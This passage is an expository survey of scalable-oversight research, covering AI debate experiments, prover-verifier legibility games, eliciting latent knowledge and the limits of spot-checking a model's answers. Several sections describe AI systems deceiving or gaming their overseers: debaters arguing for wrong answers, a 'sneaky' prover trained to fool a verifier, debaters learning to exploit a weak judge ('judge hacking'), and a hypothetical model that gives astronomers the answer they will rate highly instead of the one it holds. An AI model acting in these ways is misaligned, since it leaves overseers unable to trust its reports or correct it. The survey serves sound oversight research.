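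Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve true claims that failed. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one reviewer describes a character called Ruth who endures an old racist at work, a driver whose truck pours out smoke, and a stranger who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but hardly any single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases. They might, but the experiment can't distinguish a true claim that needs a larger tree from one that no tree could handle.

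### Debates about a hidden story

In a debate, the opponent can answer a misleading quotation by explaining what it leaves out. To test how much this helps, researchers have used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judge, who has little or no access to the story, must choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

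The early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about a story, using at most 500 characters plus a few quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to consult the story and pick an answer. About half the questions had a wrong option that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On those questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the quotations, and 72% when they saw both quotations and arguments, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments didn't. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

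Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments made no significant difference either. This time, judges had five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. With only the story and quotations, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 17% of the time. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time. A stronger incentive to decline when unsure reduced wrong answers to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

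The first clear success came when the judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their participants from a university debating team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were accurate. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

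Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who must defend a randomly chosen answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In an average debate, they saw only 3.5% of the story the questions were about. The researchers estimated that someone with the whole story would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

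*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. For every turn, the model wrote sixteen arguments and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in both studies. Michael and colleagues' judges did not answer the questions alone, but before the debates they nearly always gave each answer a probability close to 50%.

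| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people debate, people judge | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debates, people judge | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debates, people judge | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debates and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making debaters more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy, but making unopposed advisers more persuasive reduced it. When Khan and colleagues selected more strongly for arguments that judges liked, models defending right answers gained more than models defending wrong ones, but only if an opponent could reply. This supports the hope behind debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but only weakly, because the models' training had already inclined them to honesty.

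### Why a hidden story is a favourable case

These experiments meet most of the conditions for a checkable argument from the start. The evidence exists, because the researchers used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Software checks the quotations, so the judge can't be mistaken about whether a passage is in the story. The debaters can read the whole story, which leaves little room for obfuscated arguments. The judge lacks only the text, and a judge who lacked the skill to follow the argument would be much harder to help.

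Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations matter. Model judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, since the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This fits the early result with human judges, in which quotations helped the judges but arguments did not. In both studies, most of the benefit came from material the judge could trust without following any reasoning, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can assess a long chain of inferences.

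Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they noted, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it. They also pointed out that stronger models may know things from training that they can't cite. For example, a model might have inferred what Plato ate but have no passage to quote.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge had a sufficient argument for it. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when the model defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggested that judges noticed when the model lied badly. Judges also guess, and some of their guesses are right. A judge who had conclusive evidence in 68% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest would be right 84% of the time, the same as Michael and colleagues'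 judges.

Wrong verdicts are just as hard to interpret. The answer may have no argument tree, the debater may have failed to find it, or the judge may have misjudged a good argument. When the debate is about a hidden story, researchers can check the text to see what went wrong. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. Similar inattention had apparently spoiled many of the early physics debates too. Only 4% involved an answer that the story left implicit. (One debate could have several faults.) So in most of these cases, a better argument or a more careful judge would probably have led to the right verdict.

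Outside such experiments, there is often no text to go back to. Even repeated rejections of a correct answer to a research question would not prove that it has no good argument, because a more skilful debater might later win with one. We therefore can't use accuracy scores to work out how many correct answers lack a tree. Michael and colleagues noted, in discussing debate's limits, that on some questions the best arguments may be too complex for any judge to understand.

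### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters and was usually just a weaker model.

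Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only on the tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, and even there it did not match a judge with access to the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak. Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging debates was unfamiliar to the judges, because training had given them much more practice at answering questions.

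They also called consultancy an easy baseline to beat, since its adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. People can do well with an adviser who doesn't have to do this. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either they or the assistant did alone.

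In another of Kenton and colleagues' tests, the adviser tried to pick the right answer itself, and the judge accepted its choice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the adviser's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at recognizing when the first debater had chosen wrongly, and only slightly worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly.

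A stricter comparison is "double consultancy", in which two advisers defend opposing answers without replying to each other. If each speaks only once, the judge sees the same format as in a one-turn debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) nevertheless found that judges were more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as advisers. Debate training had changed what the models wrote, even though they did not reply to each other in these tests. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses double consultancy as a baseline, along with a judge who answers alone. Its questions require expert-level reasoning, and the advising models already disagree about the answers, so no model has to defend an answer other than its own.

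### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction stories had no reason to prefer one answer, but people do have one on many important questions. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that whether an argument agreed with people's beliefs affected their rating of its quality about three times as much as its actual quality did. Such a judge could reject a sound argument no matter how small its steps were.

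In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. They gave a verdict, questioned either two debaters or one adviser over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. The debaters and advisers were copies of the model GPT-4o, with relevant sources to cite.

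The share of correct verdicts rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Sceptics gained seven percentage points from debate, about the same as people with mainstream views, but they also gained five from consultancy, so the results do not establish that debate was better for them. Mainstream judges lost more than seven points in consultancy. Those who started out right stayed right only 39.5% of the time when an adviser argued for the wrong answer. Debate's main benefit in this study was to keep people from abandoning correct beliefs. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

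A larger trial from October 2026 also removed the sources, and its questions were not based on any hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

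Debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while consultancy again made no significant difference. But 57.6% is still low. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct verdicts from 92 people, and guessing by coin toss would produce at least 53 correct verdicts about 9% of the time. Judges who merely lost confidence in a false belief and began to guess would also improve from 41% to 50%. Lay judges of short debates therefore seem to be much less reliable when nobody can show them a verified passage, though the two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

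Experiments have given mixed results on whether models judge better than people. People did better than models in Khan and colleagues' debates. In Rahman and colleagues' study, models playing characters with human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-5.2 could already answer most of the questions without debate, so its result is weak evidence that debate helps judges with questions beyond their ability.

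Judges could also return a third verdict, "not established", when they are unsure. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Carro and colleagues needed a threshold of 85% confidence to reach 75% accuracy, which left only 28% of the verdicts. Even very confident judges can be overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

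### Training against a fallible judge, and juries

In all these trials except the one on self-play, the debaters could not learn a particular judge's weaknesses through training. Carro and colleagues summarise several relevant studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call "judge hacking". In newer work, Kenton and colleagues found that models trained by debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training on feedback from an AI. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

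Voudouris and colleagues showed in theory that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and proposed juries with varied members as a remedy. Carro and colleagues tested juries. When they combined the verdicts of people who had watched the same debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting jurors talk to each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

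Juries of models gained less. Carro and colleagues gave some jurors a true belief about the topic and the others a false one, then let them discuss each debate. In juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, jurors in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and those with the correct belief gave way more often than those with the false one. Expanding the jury from three copies to seven brought no significant improvement, but discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in juries of seven that mixed five different models, each with its own persona.

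## Answers reached by learned judgement rather than by steps

Even a judge who never misjudges a step can check only the steps that a debater provides, and a system that reached its answer without steps may have none to give. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about what follows from what, as in logic or computation, which is how someone works out that 17 × 24 is 408. Debate is a method for checking this kind of knowledge. The other way is learning from data and generalising, which is how someone recognises their sister's voice from one word on the phone.

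Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer in many more situations than those where they could write an argument that establishes this confidence for a layperson. The argument would have to be written in a reasonable time and use only steps that the layperson can understand and verify.

Barnes and Christiano formed this impression during their work on debate, and nobody has counted the situations. The claim also depends on how much time and education people have. An expert with unlimited time, or a better-educated judge, might close much of the gap. Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows has some long argument made of steps people can understand. They doubt that these arguments are short or robust enough for anyone to use, but they don't deny the weak factored cognition hypothesis.

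### How a short judgement becomes a long argument

Experts think in concepts that laypeople lack. A strong chess player might say that White is better because Black has a bad bishop and an exposed king, and that might be enough for another strong player. A beginner would also need to know what makes a bishop bad, why Black can't free it, how White could attack the king and why the defences fail. Each of these explanations uses further concepts. Suppose every sentence contains four unfamiliar concepts, and explaining each one takes ten sentences in simpler terms. Explaining one sentence then takes 40 sentences, explaining those takes 1,600, and explaining those takes 64,000.

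Mathematicians avoid this growth by proving a lemma once and citing it afterwards. That works because a lemma holds in every case it covers, whereas a learned concept can have exceptions. In chess, a "bad bishop", one stuck behind its own pawns, is usually a handicap but is sometimes essential to the defence, and a strong player senses which case applies. "A bad bishop loses" would therefore be a false leaf, and a true version would need a list of exceptions that nobody has written down.

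The expert may also trust the concept because of experience rather than an argument from simpler principles. Splitting the judgement into smaller ones then only produces more judgements that have usually worked, none of which the layperson can confirm.

Writing out the long version can also leave the expert unable to defend it, because the expert spots mistakes by using the compact concepts, and the expanded argument no longer contains them. The expert is then no better able to find a mistake than a debater facing an obfuscated argument.

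### Arguing from the evidence behind the judgement

One could object that the data a judgement was learned from can serve as an argument for it. A surveyor who thinks a house is sinking could say that 184 of the last 200 houses with similar cracks had failing foundations. Each house is a leaf that the judge can look up, and the judge combines the leaves by counting. This argument is also stable, which is the kind that the protocols for bounded debaters handle well.

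The objection is right about many cases. Insurers and doctors use scoring systems that started as somebody's experience and now consist of a few measurements and a table. But the method requires a description of what makes the cases alike, and recognising "cracks like these" may be what took the surveyor twenty years to learn. The judge can count the 200 houses and still be unable to tell whether this one belongs with them. An opponent can then offer another 200 houses with somewhat similar cracks, most of them sound.

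Even when the relevant features have names, each may carry too little weight for a person to assess. Suppose that 1,000 independent details of a medical scan are each 1.01 times as likely to appear if the patient has a disease as if the patient doesn't. Starting from even odds, the details together make the disease about 21,000 times as likely as its absence. A judge who looks at one detail can't distinguish a ratio of 1.01 from a ratio of 1. Yet if all the ratios were 1, the scan would be no evidence, and if they were 0.99, it would be overwhelming evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. The tree has only 1,000 leaves, but a tiny bias in how the judge weighs them decides the verdict. The judge would also have to confirm that the details are independent.

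Learned judgement is an obstacle in a debate only where the debaters have it and the judge doesn't. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that people easily recognise a face but can hardly explain in words why it belongs to a particular person. If the judge knows Anna, a debater can show her photograph, and the judge can check the claim "this is Anna" without further argument.

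One participant in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's report concedes that debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and mentions a different method, called imitative generalisation or "learning the prior". Roughly, an AI searches for a set of written notes that people find plausible and that would help them predict the known data. People, or models that imitate them, then use the notes to answer new questions. The method depends on putting what can be learned from the data into words. What the surveyor has learned about cracks might fit into notes, after some effort, but notes covering everything a large model has absorbed could be so long that people would need amplification or debate just to consult them.

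### A fact that a model uses and nobody can check

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a model on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead.

Suppose that a model trained on much longer records is so accurate that it must be allowing for Jupiter's pull on Saturn. Some quantity inside the model then serves as Jupiter's mass, which is about 318 times the Earth's. The astronomers ask the model how heavy Jupiter is. They have no way to weigh a planet, but they know that Jupiter has about 1,300 times the Earth's volume, so they expect it to be about 1,300 times as heavy.

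Training could produce a model that answers in either of two ways:

- It converts its internal quantity into words and says "318 Earths".
- It works out which answer the astronomers would rate most highly and says "1,300 Earths".

The two models give the same answers to every question about positions, which the astronomers can check. Their answers about mass differ, and the astronomers reward the wrong one. If the astronomers had no expectations about the mass, they would rate both answers equally, and training would not favour the correct one.

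Christiano calls facts like Jupiter's mass in this example inaccessible. He defines a fact as accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also reports this one correctly. A person's next words are accessible because we can wait to hear them, but their thoughts may not be, even though a model that predicts their words well probably represents those thoughts somehow. Researchers now call the task of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge".

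Christiano also gives a reason to expect the second kind of model. A model needs extra machinery to translate an internal quantity into words. Once it understands the people who train it, it needs less to give the best-rated answer, because it can use the predictions it already makes. Asking many related questions and checking that the answers agree doesn't obviously help, since a model that predicts the ratings can choose consistent answers. He hoped that looking inside the model, even crudely, might distinguish the two kinds, but he saw no clear way forward.

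In the most demanding sense, the "correct" answer is the one people would want the AI to give if they knew everything it knows. "318 Earths" is correct in this sense, and there is an argument for it that the astronomers could check. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and they could test it on falling stones and comets before using it to work out Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons. But nobody in their world has found this argument, and their training method cannot reach the answer even though the argument exists.

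Christiano worried about intuitions, such as the sense that some code will be hard to maintain. He worried little about scientific theories, because they are usually very simple. Someone defending an intuition may only be able to say that it belongs to a large group of intuitions, built up over years, that seem to predict well. He therefore doubted that amplification or debate could be enough on their own. His conclusion assumes that many important judgements have no simple theory behind them, which is plausible, but people would have said the same about the motions of the planets before Newton.

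### When training rewards only the right answer

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how training affects legibility, meaning how easily a judge can check a written solution. They used primary-school arithmetic problems. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45.

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose sharply. Its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Paid workers had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the model's early solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of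 language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the workers made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

The researchers then tried to train for legibility as well, in a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier with roughly a thousandth of its computing power. Each round had two stages:

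1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover is told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky one for incorrect solutions that it finds convincing.

The sneaky prover's tricks go into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that worked once soon stops working. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. The workers also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly, although nobody had trained it on human judgements. By the end its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, but its accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner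 and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate provers, but their solutions were also hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If better settings would not have fixed the first, a judge can be too weak for this method to work.

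Every correct answer in the study has an argument that a human can check, because every problem has a solution of a few lines that a child can follow, like the one about Shawna's father. Training didn't reward the first model for writing these solutions. The experiment shows that training for correct answers doesn't by itself produce arguments people can check, even when those arguments are short and easy.

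### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions legible, because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that had to be easy for the judge to check. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn its working into a legible solution.

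Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separated solving from explaining in small open models. They trained a solver only to give correct answers, which raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0% on a test of 1,024 school problems. They then trained a translator to rewrite each solution for a weaker verifier, rewarding it for convincing text when the solver was right and penalising it for convincing text when the solver was wrong. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the final accuracy was 56.9%. Making the solutions easier to check therefore lost almost no accuracy.

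A prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%. That comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee report that in the original study the gap was between about 60% and 80%, and they suggest that their prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also did not test the translations on people. They report that the texts became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that a person would catch the errors.

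The result supports the view that in the earlier experiment the checkable version had merely not been produced. It is weaker evidence about harder problems, where the translator may have to find an argument that the solver never had. Kim and Lee prove that, in an idealised form of their game, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts all correct translations and no wrong answers. But their proof allows the verifier to be any function, including one that recognises the right answer without reading the argument. A real judge is relevant only because they can't do that, so the theorem does not show that a limited judge could follow the translation.

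### Right answers with wrong proofs

A solution can also reach the correct answer by unsound reasoning. The sums of the first few odd numbers are 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Someone who notices that these are squares and answers "n²" for the sum of the first n odd numbers is right but hasn't proved it. The proof takes one line, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Extending a pattern fails in a second problem, which is to count the regions inside a circle when every pair of points on it is joined by a straight line. One to five points in general position give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests 32 for six points, but there are 31. Marking only the final answer rewards guessing from the pattern in the first problem and penalizes it in the second, without checking for a proof in either.

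Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding models for correct final answers raised their scores from poor to nearly perfect within about a year on mathematics contests that ask for a number. But the same models frequently wrote invalid proofs, and they often declared a proof valid when it contained an obvious logical flaw.

The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians had scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers rewarded the grader for matching these scores, but it could give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. So they trained another model to check whether each reported flaw was real and justified the score. By that model's own rating, the quality of the grader's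 criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before.

They then rewarded a proof-writing model for good grades. When asked to assess its own proofs, the model tended to call them correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes. They therefore based about three quarters of the final reward on the proof and a quarter on how accurately the model assessed it, so that the model got a higher reward for admitting an error than for denying it.

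For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 separate times, and rewrote the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

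Contest problems come with solutions that people have written and checked, so the earlier invalid proofs show only that the models had not produced a valid argument. When the models were later rewarded for proofs instead of answers, they produced many valid ones. Because every problem in such a test has a known proof, the test can't contain a correct answer that lacks one.

In 2026 the question moved from contests to research, where no official solution exists. Nie and colleagues' OSVerify program found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, but the main conclusions held once the arguments were repaired. As in the contests, valid arguments existed that the first drafts did not contain. For manuscripts that nobody has verified, there is no way yet to tell whether a correct theorem has a repairable proof or the model guessed it.

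### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

To find learned judgement that people lack, researchers need a field where a machine is clearly better than people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions without looking ahead, with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network for concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

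Researchers studying AlphaZero treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions associated with the plans it chose. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and if it was easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human ones. Each concept came as a set of positions in which it mattered, without a name or definition.

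Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and some of the lines it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. A move counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's. The numbers of positions below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

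| Grandmaster | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, though the last by only one position. The numbers are small and the positions varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that tried both sets without the lesson in between, so an easier second set could explain some of the gain.

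The grandmasters' comments are more informative about what they had learned. In one position, the grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to another square, where it attacks a knight's post and tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, which gives a purpose to a detour that looks like a waste of time. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, and would be lost without that weakness. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the detour clever and explained what was wrong with Black's pawn. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

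So this move had a short argument, at least for a judge of that strength. A beginner given the same lines would not see why White is better after losing the queen, and would need at least one more layer of explanation, probably several.

Another concept, which involved giving up material for space and active pieces, was not successfully taught. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first positions, but rejected it in a later one because Black could keep an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook defending that pawn was badly placed. Schut and colleagues think that the concept may need more examples, and that people weigh factors such as material and king safety differently. They also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

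The lesson consisted of examples and a few lines of play, not a tree that covered every reply. If such a lesson works, the judge learns the concept and can see that a claim is true without the thousands of steps it used to need. Teaching the judge is therefore an alternative to writing out the argument. However, this method demands a lot of the judge, and four of the best players in the world are about as favourable a group of pupils as anyone could find. It also has no protection against a dishonest teacher. A system that picks the examples could teach a concept that makes its wrong answers look right, and the pupil would grow just as confident. The grandmasters could calculate some lines themselves, but they accepted AlphaZero's judgement partly because it wins.

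We can't infer from the study how much of AlphaZero's judgement people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another AI failed to learn. People's failure to learn one of the remaining concepts also doesn't show that there is no argument for it. As with the endgame tables, every correct judgement of a position can be justified by a complete tree of moves, and nobody has proved that there is no shorter argument for a chess player's sense that a rook is on the wrong square.

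## Grounds for accepting an answer that nobody can argue for

When AlphaZero rates a rook as badly placed, players who accept this because the program wins its games are relying on its track record. The wins are evidence about the program, and only indirectly about the rook. A judge can have this kind of evidence for an answer whose argument is missing or too long to use, but then has to take on trust what an argument tree would have let them check.

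### A clean record of 300 checks

Suppose an overseer picks 300 of a system's answers at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would pass this test with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a system with a higher error rate would pass even less often. John D. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) gives the shortcut that an event nobody has seen in N observations probably has a chance below 3/N. Showing with the same confidence that an error rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without an error.

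According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the bound requires that the trials be independent and that each have the same probability of failure. Without independence, the bound can be much weaker. Suppose the 300 questions cover ten randomly chosen topics, and the system gets everything right in a topic it understands and everything wrong in one it misunderstands. The overseer has then made only ten independent observations, and the system could misunderstand up to 26% of topics.

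Picking at random satisfies the second condition even if some questions are harder than others, because each pick has the same chance of landing on an error. But the bound then covers only the questions that the overseer picked from. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and nobody can check 1,000 of the answers. If the overseer checks 300 of the other 9,000 and finds no errors, the error rate among those 9,000 is probably below 1%. The system could still be wrong about all of the remaining 1,000, which would bring the overall error rate to nearly 11%. Picking from all 10,000 doesn't help, because about 30 of the 300 picks would be questions that nobody can check.

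Those 1,000 questions are not a random tenth of the total. People can't check them because the evidence is gone, the argument is too long or the answer depends on learned judgement, and any of these could also make the system more likely to be wrong. The system may also be less reliable on these questions if training corrected its errors only on questions that people could check. The model that tells the astronomers what they expect to hear about Jupiter's mass would have the same perfect record on the planets' positions as an honest model, so that record, however long, is no evidence of which one they have.

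An overseer can do better if checking the 1,000 questions is slow or expensive but still possible. They could pick 300 at random and pay for months of expert work on each, or wait years for the outcome. If all 300 answers turn out to be right, the bound covers every question that this effort could have settled, but not questions like what Plato had for lunch. The overseer also has to trust that the system couldn't tell which answers someone would check.

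People often choose tasks for AI systems because the results are easy to check. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes automating research into fixing known alignment failures, such as deception, a task it chose partly because public benchmarks can measure success. It contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as research on scalable oversight. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass. A good record on the benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how well the system does on hard-to-supervise tasks, where an overseer most needs evidence.

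### From questions people can check to harder ones

Researchers can test whether training on easy or poorly checked questions carries over to harder ones. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, many of which were wrong. On language tasks, the resulting model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, GPT-4 closed only about a tenth of the gap.

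Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on easy questions usually improved its performance on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. This was encouraging for oversight because it suggested that people could label the questions they understand and rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

Later work found this less reliable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from which test-takers get it right. The researchers trained models on questions from some levels and tested them on others. Across model families and sizes, the benefit of training fell significantly as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than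 the test questions.

If the benefit shrinks steadily with distance, an overseer might measure the decline on questions people can check and extrapolate it. Suppose people can check answers at difficulty levels 1 to 6. The overseer can train a system on levels 1 to 3, see how much accuracy it loses on levels 4 to 6, and expect a similar loss on levels 7 to 9. But this assumes that level 7 differs from level 6 only in difficulty.

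The experiments can't test that assumption, because researchers need an answer key to score the hard questions. Someone can therefore check all of those questions, usually the people who wrote the benchmark. On questions without an answer key, a system may also generalise in the wrong way. GPT-4 outperformed its weak supervisor because it did not copy all of the supervisor's mistakes, but a more capable system might learn to predict and repeat them, like the model that gave the astronomers the answers they expected. A judge who relies on generalisation has to trust that this hasn't happened.

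### Dyson's reversed powers

A judge can sometimes have evidence about the answer itself that falls short of proof. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave an example in the 2006 book *What We Believe but Cannot Prove*. He claimed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 (other than 1) never gives a power of 5. For instance, 131,072 is a power of 2, but 270,131 is not a power of 5. Dyson believed that the claim is true and has no proof.

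The reasoning for it uses what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. If we know how likely A and B are but know of no connection between them, we estimate the chance of both by multiplying. For Dyson's claim, it works like this:

1. For any length k, there are at most four powers of 2 and two powers of 5 with k digits. That makes at most eight pairs that could match.
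2. Nothing seems to connect the digits of a power of 2 with those of a power of 5, so treat the reversed power of 2 as a random k-digit number. There are 9 × 10^(k−1) such numbers, and each pair matches with a chance of one in that many.
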